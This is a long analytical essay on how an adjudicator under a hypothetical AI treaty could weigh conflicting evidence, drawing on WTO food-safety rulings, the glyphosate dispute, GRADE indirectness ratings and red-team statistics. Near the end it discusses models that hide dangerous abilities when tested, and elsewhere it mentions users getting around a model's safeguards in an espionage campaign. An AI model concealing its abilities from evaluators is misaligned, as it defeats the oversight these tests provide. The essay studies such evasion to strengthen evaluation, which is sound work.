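The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not show any minimum level of risk, so it did not reject the estimate for being small. It also held that a government may sometimes act on a minority scientific view, and that a risk assessment need not be a laboratory study and could cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist".

That mattered for the Europeans' other argument, that farmers might misuse the hormones without inspectors noticing. The panel had dismissed this as a matter of policy, outside the scope of a risk assessment. The Appellate Body called that a fundamental legal error, but the Europeans still lost on this point because they had never assessed how likely misuse was. Only one of the conference papers they cited discussed the problem systematically, and it proposed a way to study misuse but did not investigate any.

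The Appellate Body therefore upheld the finding that the ban was not based on a risk assessment. The European Commission still welcomed the ruling, which reversed two of the panel's three conclusions.

### Apples and fire blight

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apples, pears and several other plants. *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, an academic comment on the case, explains that wind, rain, insects and birds carry bacteria from infected fruit to open flowers. To keep the disease out, Japan required three inspections a year of American orchards that exported apples. It also rejected an orchard's fruit if fire blight appeared within 500 meters of it, even if the orchard was healthy.

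Japan's 1999 risk assessment judged all the plants that might bring in fire blight as one group. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this was not specific enough, because the risk varies considerably from plant to plant. Nursery plants have sometimes spread the disease, but ripe apples without symptoms are unlikely even to be infected.

Suppose nursery plants have a 5% chance of introducing the disease each year and apples have a 0.001% chance. The combined chance is about 5% with or without the apples, so it is almost useless for deciding whether to restrict them. The Appellate Body made a similar point in a footnote, saying that "risk of cancer" means nothing under the agreement unless a cause is named, as in "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes".

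Japan objected that organizing an assessment was a question of method, and that it was free to choose its method. The Appellate Body agreed that a country may study many routes together, as long as it then estimates the likelihood for each one. It also faulted Japan for considering only the restrictions already in place, and said an assessment should not become a way to justify a decision after the fact.

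Plenty of evidence dealt specifically with apples, and it contradicted Japan's case. Even if an infected apple arrived, the bacteria could reach a living plant only through a series of events that the panel considered unlikely and that no experiment had demonstrated. The panel called the risk negligible and Japan's restrictions "clearly disproportionate" to it.

Japan made two further arguments. The first was that unripe or damaged apples, which can carry the disease, might reach Japan through a mistake or a crime. The panel agreed that Japan could consider this risk, but Japan had to prove the facts it asserted. Its only evidence about American export controls was a shipment to Taiwan that contained moth larvae, and nothing suggested that unripe or damaged apples had ever reached Japan.

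Japan also relied on a clause that allows provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. A country that uses it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Japan argued that the research had left important questions unresolved. The Appellate Body replied that scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years, and their work was good enough to assess the risk from apples. The clause could still apply to a heavily studied problem if the research had produced no reliable answer.

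### Who benefits from a demand for specific evidence

Critics of such rulings complain that demanding specific evidence favors opponents of regulation. General evidence of a danger usually comes first, while a study of the exact product, dose and route takes time and money. Until someone does that study, the product stays on sale, and the company selling it may have the best data.

The ruling on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), supports this. The Europeans had only the IARC monographs, which covered the class of hormones that MGA imitates. The United States and Canada knew of assessments of MGA itself but declined to submit them, saying they were proprietary and confidential. The Appellate Body noted "an almost complete absence of evidence" and upheld the finding that the Europeans had no risk assessment for MGA, so the United States and Canada won on this point although they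 had withheld the assessments.

The complaint fits the rest of the two cases less well, because scientists had done the specific studies on the other five hormones and on the apples, and the results favored the exporters. Without a specificity requirement, a government could protect its farmers from competition by citing any real but distant danger. The Appellate Body had also eased the burden on regulators by letting them use another country's assessment and by requiring the country that challenged a restriction to make an initial case before the regulator had to answer.

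Parties still disagreed about how far a panel should defer to the regulator's reading of the science. Japan asked for some discretion in weighing the evidence, but the Appellate Body refused to make the panel prefer Japan's view to that of the experts. When the hormones dispute returned in 2008, the Appellate Body again found legal errors in a panel's approach. According to the Europeans' account in a WTO news item (2008), it held that panels should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the assessment, not decide which science is best. That standard gives regulators more discretion, though the account comes from the side that benefited.

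### Glyphosate: one chemical, two conclusions

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It based this on what it considered sufficient evidence from animal experiments and limited evidence from studies of people. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans.

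EFSA gave two main reasons for the difference. The European assessment covered glyphosate alone, whereas IARC also used studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA also considered studies that IARC had not, including unpublished ones from manufacturers. IARC relies on publicly available evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also disagreed with IARC, said it had used a "significantly more extensive and relevant dataset", according to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026).

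### Did one agency judge hazard and the other risk?

Another common explanation for the disagreement is that IARC judged hazard, the capacity to cause harm at all, while the regulators judged risk, the probability of harm at the doses people actually receive. If this were right, other agencies that assess hazard should agree with IARC.

| Body | What it assessed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Hazard, using studies of glyphosate and of commercial products | Probably carcinogenic |
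| EFSA, 2015 | Hazard and risk of glyphosate itself | Unlikely to pose a cancer hazard |
| WHO and UN food agency committee, 2016 | Risk from glyphosate in food | Unlikely to cause cancer |
| European Chemicals Agency, 2017 and 2022 | Hazard of glyphosate itself | Does not meet EU criteria for a carcinogen |

*Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, from the Romanian site G4Food, explains that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses only hazard, yet ECHA twice disagreed with IARC. EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, so the distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain the main conflict. It accounts much better for the difference between IARC and the 2016 committee, whose finding about food is compatible with IARC's. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) likewise distinguishes trace amounts in food, which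 little evidence suggests are dangerous, from the exposure of people who spray the chemical.

The difference between pure glyphosate and commercial products may explain more. Farmers spray commercial products, so studies of farmers can't easily separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the other ingredients, but animal experiments can. In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a study of 1,020 rats that received either pure glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers from before birth until the age of two. The abstract, which Nass reproduces in full in the campaigning blog post *What is the most recent, independent evidence that glyphosate and the mixtures*, reports more tumors in all three groups. If that is correct, the other ingredients can't be the whole explanation.

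Other scientists dispute the result. According to G4Food, Germany's risk assessment institute found no clear relationship between dose and effect for some of the tumors and asked for the raw data. ECHA's experts later decided that the study did not justify reclassifying glyphosate. EFSA has not yet reported on what the study means for people at realistic doses.

The agencies' use of different studies explains only part of the conflict, because they also disagreed about some of the same animal experiments. IARC considered the animal evidence sufficient and the European agencies did not. This scientific disagreement would remain even if they had all assessed the same substance and used the same files.

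### What regulators and courts did next

The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate until December 2033. Origo's *Vigyázat* (2025) reports that the European Commission asked both agencies to examine the Ramazzini study after it appeared. Bayer, which now owns Roundup's original maker, Monsanto, called the study unreliable. The campaign group PAN Europe objects that EU authorities had known about the leukemia results since 2023 and renewed the approval anyway. Ypaithros' *Pan Europe* reports that the group has challenged the renewal in the EU's General Court.

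A US court set aside the human-health part of the EPA's glyphosate assessment in 2022, and the agency is now preparing a new one. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) says the new assessment will cover commercial products, food and exposure at work. This is a sensible response to mismatched evidence, because the agency can assess each kind of exposure separately instead of arguing over one verdict for all.

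The evidence on glyphosate is still changing. In 2017, a large study of farm workers by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found no link between glyphosate and cancer. In November 2026, NIH scientists published three new analyses of existing research. Interia's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* reports that the analyses found stronger signs of cancer in rodents than in people. Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link* reports that the association with certain blood cancers in people was positive but inconsistent. The analyses had not yet been peer reviewed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who requested them, once belonged to a legal team that won a case over Roundup.

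In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on glyphosate without deciding whether it causes cancer, so the ruling is not evidence that glyphosate is safe. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of the danger, and the court overturned the award by seven votes to two. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) explains that federal law puts the EPA in charge of pesticide labels, so a state can't require a different warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in her dissent that the majority had misread the law and left Durnell without a remedy.

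### Where the parallel with AI holds

A high score on a virology test is relevant to the danger from novices but not specific to it, as IARC's monographs were relevant but not specific to the risk in the hormones dispute. How often a public chatbot refuses to help with hacking is weak evidence about the risk from stolen weights, just as the risk from nursery plants is weak evidence about the risk from apples. An adjudicator could adopt the Appellate Body's rule that an assessment may cover several routes if it includes a separate conclusion for each.

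The misuse argument also applies to AI. A state can legitimately raise the risk that criminals will get around a model's safeguards, but it should have to show how likely that is, and a developer that relies on its safeguards should have to show that they work.

The glyphosate dispute shows why a construct mismatch shouldn't be accepted too easily as the explanation for a disagreement. Hazard and risk are different, and IARC assessed hazard. But this doesn't explain why ECHA disagreed with IARC, because ECHA assessed hazard too. The explanation could be checked only by finding another agency that had asked the same question as IARC. Similarly, if someone says that two AI results differ because one test used a better scaffold, the way to check is to run both tests with the same scaffold.

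### Where it breaks down

Glyphosate has been the same molecule since it went on sale in 1974, so scientists could spend two years on a rat study and still learn something about the product being sold. AI models change within months, so a rule that accepted only evidence about the exact model in dispute would nearly always favor the newest model. A treaty would need to specify when a result for an older model still counts as evidence.

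The parties' positions also differ. In the WTO cases, the accused was a government that had restricted trade, and it could commission its own research on beef or apples. Under an AI treaty, the accused would often be a developer or its host state, and the developer would control the unreleased models, the versions that don't refuse requests and the records of misuse. The closest precedent is MGA, where the Europeans lost because they lacked evidence, which their opponents would not share.

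The rule that each party must prove the facts it asserts would therefore work badly if an adjudicator under an AI treaty copied it unchanged. A state could lose because it had no access to the model, even if its suspicion was correct. Provisional restrictions would not solve this by themselves, since under the WTO clause the country that imposes a restriction must seek better evidence. An AI treaty would have to place that duty on whoever has the model, and penalize any refusal to test it or to let inspectors see the results.

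## Matching each result to the threat a treaty names

An adjudicator can't decide who should have produced missing evidence until she knows what evidence the treaty calls for. The earlier cases suggest starting with what each result measured. In each case, people treated two or more results as conflicting because they shared a subject, such as virology or hacking, although the results measured different things.

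| Case | Results that seemed to conflict | What differed most |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | An expert-level test score and a laboratory trial with no clear benefit | Person, task and outcome |
| Medical advice | Models that named the right condition and users who didn't | Person |
| Puzzle games | Two scores for GPT-6 Astra | System (the scaffold) |
| Long software tasks | Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | Outcome (what counts as success) |
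| AI research | Claude's share of Anthropic's code and the company's overall pace | Task and outcome |
| Cyberattack | Astra's Critical rating and its refusals | Safeguards |

A treaty clause has the same five particulars as a test result, even if its drafters left some unstated. The adjudicator can therefore compare each result with the clause before she compares the results with one another. Otherwise she might find that two studies agree and not notice that both tested a threat other than the one the clause names.

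### The procedure

1. Restate the clause as a system, a person, a set of safeguards, a task and outcome, and a comparator, and add the threshold that a model must not cross.
2. Do the same for each result.
3. Mark every difference between the result and the clause that someone can give a reason to care about.
4. Decide whether each difference makes the result too high, too low or uninformative as an estimate of what the clause limits.
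5. Weigh the results that are still informative.

She should settle what the clause means before the parties submit evidence. If "novice" is still undefined when the studies arrive, each state will argue for the definition that suits its own study.

The fourth step does most of the work, because a result can miss the clause and still decide the case. Let θ be the quantity that the clause limits, let μ be the quantity that the study measured, and let τ be the threshold. If every difference makes the result too low, then μ ≤ θ, and:

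if μ > τ, then θ > τ

If every difference makes the result too high, then μ ≥ θ, and:

if μ < τ, then θ < τ

| Effect of the differences | Result above the threshold | Result below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All make it too low | The model is over | Undecided |
| All make it too high | Undecided | The model is under |
| They pull in both directions | Undecided without estimates of their size | Undecided without estimates of their size |

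The lower-bound argument about scaffolds is an example of the first row. A result is uninformative when nobody knows how it relates to θ, as with a hacking score in a dispute about pathogens. Results still have sampling error, so in practice the whole confidence interval has to lie on one side of the threshold.

### Indirectness in medicine

People who write treatment guidelines have the same problem, because the best available trial often involved different patients or a different dose. Many use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system deals with "indirectness", a mismatch between the question and the evidence.

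The guideline writers state their question as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They describe each study in the same terms, based on what the investigators did rather than what they planned, since a team may plan to enroll all kinds of patients and end up with only the healthiest. If a difference between the study and the question is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, they lower the certainty by one level. They sometimes lower it by two levels, mainly when a study measured a remote stand-in for the outcome patients care about, such as calcium and phosphate metabolism instead of bone fractures.

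The same trial can be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. In a trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some of the more than 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy, and many of those invited never went. The invitations reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about two cases per 1,000 people over ten years. That figure is direct evidence for a health ministry that wants to know what a screening program would achieve. For a patient who has decided to go, it is indirect evidence and too low, because it includes people who never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for people who attend, or about six cases per 1,000.

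Guyatt and colleagues also consider which way a mismatch would shift the result. In some trials of two kidney cancer drugs, patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to the other drug, sunitinib. Switching should have narrowed the gap between the groups, but sunitinib still came out ahead, so reviewers did not need to lower their certainty that it was better. If the groups had done equally well, reviewers could not have told whether the drugs were equally good or the switching had hidden a difference.

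An AI treaty shouldn't copy GRADE's guidance on which differences matter. GRADE users seldom worry about differences between patients, because experience shows that a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. There is no comparable experience with AI, and in the British medical study the presence of a user changed the result more than anything else. GRADE's caution about stand-in outcomes applies much better to AI. Guyatt and colleagues consider it highly likely that evidence based on such outcomes will be rated lower, because treatments that improve the stand-in so often fail to help patients. A written test of laboratory knowledge is likewise a stand-in for laboratory work.

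### Can a party always find some mismatch?

No study will match a treaty clause exactly, so a state that dislikes a result can always point to some difference. If any such difference were enough to dismiss evidence, the procedure would protect the states whose lawyers were best at finding them.

Under GRADE, most differences between the patients in a trial and the patients reviewers have in mind don't affect the rating. Reviewers expect the trial patients to be somewhat older or younger, for example, and normally leave the rating alone. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) also gives criteria for judging a claim that an effect really differs between groups: whether the comparison comes from within a single trial or from different trials, whether a statistical test supports the claim, and whether the analysts named a small number of possible differences in advance and predicted the direction of each.

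The demand for a small number is important because long lists produce false alarms. If a state tests 20 differences that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An adjudicator could require each party, before it sees the results, to file a short list of the differences between the test and the threat that it considers important, explaining why each matters and which way it would shift the result. A developer that says participants in an uplift trial had too much training would then have to apply the same objection to a trial that favored the developer. If a difference is easy to test, such as a change of scaffold, the party that raises it should run the test or drop the point.

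### The same results under two clauses

Two invented clauses illustrate how a treaty's wording affects which results are relevant to it. The pathogen clause reads, "No state shall allow the release of a model that enables a novice to make a listed pathogen." The network clause reads, "No state shall allow the development of a model able to carry out a network attack unaided."

| | Pathogen clause | Network clause |
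|---|---|---|
| System | The released model, with any software the public can add | The model at any stage of development, with the strongest available scaffold |
| Person | Someone with some scientific education but little laboratory experience | None |
| Safeguards | Those in force on release, or none if the weights are public | None |
| Task and outcome | Making a listed pathogen | Completing an attack on a network |
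| Comparator | Novices with the internet but no AI model | None |
| Threshold | A success rate 10 percentage points higher | One verified success |

Several of these entries are choices, because the wording allows more than one reading. "Enables" could mean a 10-point rise or a change from impossible to possible. "Able to" could require one success or reliable success.

Suppose that a single hosted model with private weights had produced all of the results below. The figures are taken from results for several different models in earlier sections.

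| Result | Under the pathogen clause | Under the network clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 43.8% on a virology test, against 22.1% for virologists | Uninformative about uplift, but a reason to run a trial | Uninformative |
| Raises novices' accuracy on biology tasks at a computer from about 5% to over 17% | Probably too high | Uninformative |
| 5.2% of novices complete laboratory tasks with it, 6.6% without | Closest match, with differences in both directions | Uninformative |
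| Takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | Uninformative | Closest match, depending on what "network attack" means |
| Creates exploits in 2.4% of tests with default access | Uninformative | Far too low |
| Creates exploits in 92% of tests with vetted access | Uninformative | Covers only one step of an attack |
| Helps a state-backed group break into a handful of 30 organizations | Shows only that users can get around safeguards | Too high, because people made key decisions |
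| Never attacks a security system left as bait | Uninformative | Uninformative, because it measures inclination |

A state that wants a ban under the pathogen clause would probably start with the computer-based trial, where the gain was about 12 points. That is over the threshold, but it is probably too high because the participants did no laboratory work, so the trial does not settle the question.

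The laboratory trial is closer to the threat the treaty names. Novices with models scored 1.4 points lower than novices without them, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 points. If the trial matched the clause, the model would be under the threshold. But the result understates the benefit of having a model because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study between sessions. The safety classifiers were also off, so the trial overstates the benefit a hosted product would give. The researchers supplied the materials and laboratory, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the benefit.

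The adjudicator would have to ask how many points extra time and study could add. Reaching the threshold would take about 11 more points from the trial's best estimate, but only three from the top of the interval. It would be unreasonable to call the model cleared on this evidence, but it is more likely to be under the threshold than over it.

Under the network clause, the simulated takeover is the most relevant result. The testers' scaffold and their limit on computing understate what the model can do. But nobody was defending the network, and the testers gave the model access to it, which overstates the model's ability if breaking in is part of the attack. If the clause covers any network and an attack can begin from inside, one verified success puts the model over the threshold. If the drafters meant a defended network that the model must break into by itself, the result doesn't settle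 whether the model is over the threshold. The adjudicator can't determine which meaning the drafters intended by ordering more tests.

The espionage campaign and the simulation do not together show that the model can get into defended networks without help, though a state might argue that they do. The model attacked without help in the simulation, and it got into the defended networks of real organizations in the campaign. But Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that two sound findings support a joint conclusion only if the second starts from what the first established. People helped the model in the campaign, and that help may be exactly what it lacks.

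Reynolds proposes an audit that compares linked studies on five points: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Period is a useful addition to the five particulars, because both the system and the comparator change over time. An adjudicator should write a date beside each.

Small changes to the clauses would again change which evidence matters most. If the network clause barred release instead of development, the 2.4% figure would become relevant, although tests with determined attackers would be better evidence. If the clause barred models that "carry out" attacks instead of models "able to" carry them out, the bait test would matter a great deal.

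### When direct evidence is missing or out of date

A procedure that accepted only evidence matching the threat a treaty names would often leave the adjudicator with none, because a good uplift trial can take a year and a ruling may be due in a month. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warns of a growing mismatch between what people can demonstrate about models and what the leading systems can do in practice.

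Guyatt and colleagues think it is a mistake to conclude that no evidence exists when only direct evidence is missing. Indirect evidence can even be better than direct evidence. One review compared two types of heart valve for patients on dialysis. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, but studies comparing the valves directly gave only very uncertain information about bleeding. The reviewers turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, where it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They lowered their rating because this evidence was indirect, but still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

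Old evidence needs more care because conditions may have changed since it was collected. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Laboratory tests later showed that the drugs neutralized new variants of the virus much less well. The organization's guideline panel then treated the old trials as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs without waiting for new trials.

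An adjudicator could treat the 2025 laboratory trial similarly. Novices in that trial struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models gave them wrong sequences. If quick tests show that a new model doesn't make those errors, the old trial is much weaker evidence about that model.

If a new model is at least as capable as the old one and its safeguards are no stronger, it should score at least as high. An old result above the threshold therefore still counts against the new model, but one below it doesn't clear the new model. This doesn't apply when a developer strengthens the safeguards, as OpenAI did between Sol and Astra.

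In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores correlate with uplift, forecasting uplift from those scores, and running a new trial when the forecast crosses a set level. This is sensible as an alarm, but basing a ruling on the forecast would be risky because there are few past trials to learn from and they used different tasks and participants.

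They also recommend that every trial include three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. This would help match results to treaty clauses, since results for people with the model bear on a clause about novices, while results for the model alone bear on a clause about autonomous systems.

### From test scores to estimates of risk

The adjudicator may have only benchmark scores for a new model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found no cybersecurity benchmark that linked particular scores to particular threats, such as autonomous ransomware attacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management research group, has tried to establish such links.

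Its method is set out by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers choose a specific kind of attack and calculate the damage it would do in a year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI. Then they show experts a benchmark task and ask what each factor would be if that task were the hardest one a model could reliably solve. They repeat this with harder and easier tasks to map benchmark scores to levels of risk. Because the experts give ranges, they run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which produces a range of possible damage.

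In an invented case, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million:

20 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million

If a model lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the total is $24 million.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the models of the time increased the estimated risk. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked the values. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models tended to predict less uplift than the humans did.

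The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That advice is right, and it applies even more strongly to a tribunal. Nobody has yet compared the estimates with enough real attacks to know whether they are accurate. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they gave an expert to review, and he objected to all three. This shows that expert review can catch bad baseline figures, but the check didn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

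In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) starts from an uplift result instead of a benchmark score. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15%, the same as the original estimate, to 13%. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

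Such estimates are more useful to the people who write a clause than to the person who applies it. States negotiating the pathogen clause have to decide whether an uplift of 10 points is too much, and Righetti's calculation estimates the risk they would be accepting. Once they have set the threshold, the adjudicator only has to decide whether the model crosses it, because recalculating the risk in every case would reopen the negotiation.

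She might still use the method to estimate how much a mismatch distorts a result. Guyatt and colleagues leave this kind of modeling out of their core method because they expect it to add little. The case for it is stronger in AI, where direct evidence is rarer, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives a reason for caution. The more abstract the conclusion someone draws from a benchmark, the more conditions have to hold, and the argument can fail at each one.

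### How far one result should change a belief

After sorting the results, the adjudicator has to decide how much each one should count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which people try to get harmful output from a model. The calculation uses odds:

new odds of danger = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Let a dangerous model produce harmful output at a rate p₁, and an acceptable one at a lower rate p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, then:

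likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07, so someone who began at 50% should lower their estimate of the chance of danger to about 7%. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the estimate falls only to about 44%. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

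How one harmful output among the 520 changes the estimated probability that the model is dangerous depends on the assumed failure rates. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it raises the estimate from 50% to about 61%. But with the higher pair of rates, a dangerous model should have failed about five times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable.

This applies to clauses about how often a model does something. The network clause is about whether a model can do something at all. A single success that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, even though hundreds of failures may mean little.

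Kaur also shows that a few good attempts can provide as much evidence as thousands of poor ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team would lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 10%. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to do the same at the rate of 1 in 1,000. The team's hundred or so prompts count as one attempt because each depends on the last. Measuring the team's success rate requires testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

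### Conflicts that survive matching

Some results match the clause and each other and still disagree. Small samples are the easiest cause to deal with. If the gap is within sampling error, the adjudicator should combine the results instead of choosing between them. For two trials with equal groups, one with 300 people per group and an uplift of 1 point and one with 100 per group and an uplift of 7, a simple weighted average is:

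(300 × 1 + 100 × 7) / 400 = 2.5 points

If the combined interval still includes the threshold, she needs a larger trial, and arguing about the two existing ones won't replace it.

A faulty test needs to be repaired, as with SWE-bench Pro. If the developer has kept the questions secret, an independent auditor needs access to them. If nobody can check a suspected fault, the adjudicator should consider whether her ruling would change without that test. If it would, she should give the test little weight.

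Models that behave differently when tested are the worst problem, because more tests of the same kind don't solve it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 5% chance that a model with the ability would hide it in every test. Even if endless testing would expose any model that didn't hide it, a perfect record leaves the chance of danger at:

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%

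If the chance of hiding is 20%, the figure is about 17%. The same deception could explain all ten clean tests, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues likewise expect that failing to bring out models' full abilities would cause underestimates in every risk model at once, and that this uncertainty would outweigh any other.

The adjudicator needs another kind of evidence to lower that figure, such as results from further training meant to bring out hidden abilities or from an examination of the model's internal workings. Testers could also train a model to hide an ability and see whether their methods uncover it. If the methods miss it, a clean result from them deserves much less trust.

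### Default rules and the cost of mistakes

When the evidence isn't enough to settle a case, a default rule decides it. The drafters can choose among several default rules, and different people bear the consequences of a mistake under each.

| Default rule | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|
| The accusing state must prove danger | Possible victims, if the model is dangerous |
| The developer must rule danger out | The developer and its customers, if the model is safe |
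| The adjudicator rules against whoever withheld evidence | The party that withheld it |
| A temporary restriction applies while testing continues | The developer during the restriction, possible victims after it ends |
| The ruling on the previous model stands | Possible victims if the new model is worse, the developer if it is safer |

Kaur's paper connects the choice to the size of the harm. If wrongly allowing a model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, the adjudicator should allow it only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. An adjudicator who starts at 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. A test of 915 prompts with no failures could supply this if the rate of concern is 1 in 100 and an acceptable model would fail half as often. If the rate of concern is 1 in 10,000, the test would need more than 92,000 prompts.

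Vaccaro and colleagues also consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance, not just report "no significant difference". The limit has to fit the treaty clause. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that a trial should be able to detect. In the laboratory trial, where 6.6% succeeded without models, the pathogen clause's 10 percentage points would bring the success rate to 16.6%, only about two and a half times as high, and a trial designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss that.

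The possible harm under the pathogen clause is so large that the developer should have to rule out danger, at least before it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. But the developer can withdraw a hosted product or tighten its safeguards, so a state could reasonably allow a limited release while a trial is under way.

The network clause is harder because a ban on development deprives the developer of the whole model, including its harmless uses. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so requiring proof of safety before training begins would amount to banning all training. The drafters could instead require tests at fixed points during training and stop the work when a result crosses the threshold. If the clause covers even poorly defended networks, one mistake is also likely to do less harm than a pandemic would, which weakens the case for putting the whole burden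 on the developer. The treaty could sensibly use different defaults for its two clauses.

States will disagree about the cost ratio, because a country that hosts several large AI developers could lose much more from a strict rule than a country with none. If the treaty doesn't set the ratio, each adjudicator will choose their own, so the states should agree on it when they negotiate the clause.

Ruling against a party that withholds evidence avoids some of this dispute, and it would have changed the result for the hormone MGA, where the exporters kept their studies confidential. This rule works only if someone has the evidence or could easily get it. It also depends on who decides what to test. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often decide for themselves what outside testers examine, so a developer could hand over every result it has without ever having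 tested for the capability in dispute. To prevent this, the adjudicator would need the power to order a specific test.

A temporary restriction needs a rule for what happens when its term ends. If it lapses automatically, a developer gains by delaying the tests, but if it continues until someone proves the model safe, a rival state gains by disputing every test. The treaty could extend the restriction when the developer caused the delay and end it when the rival state did.
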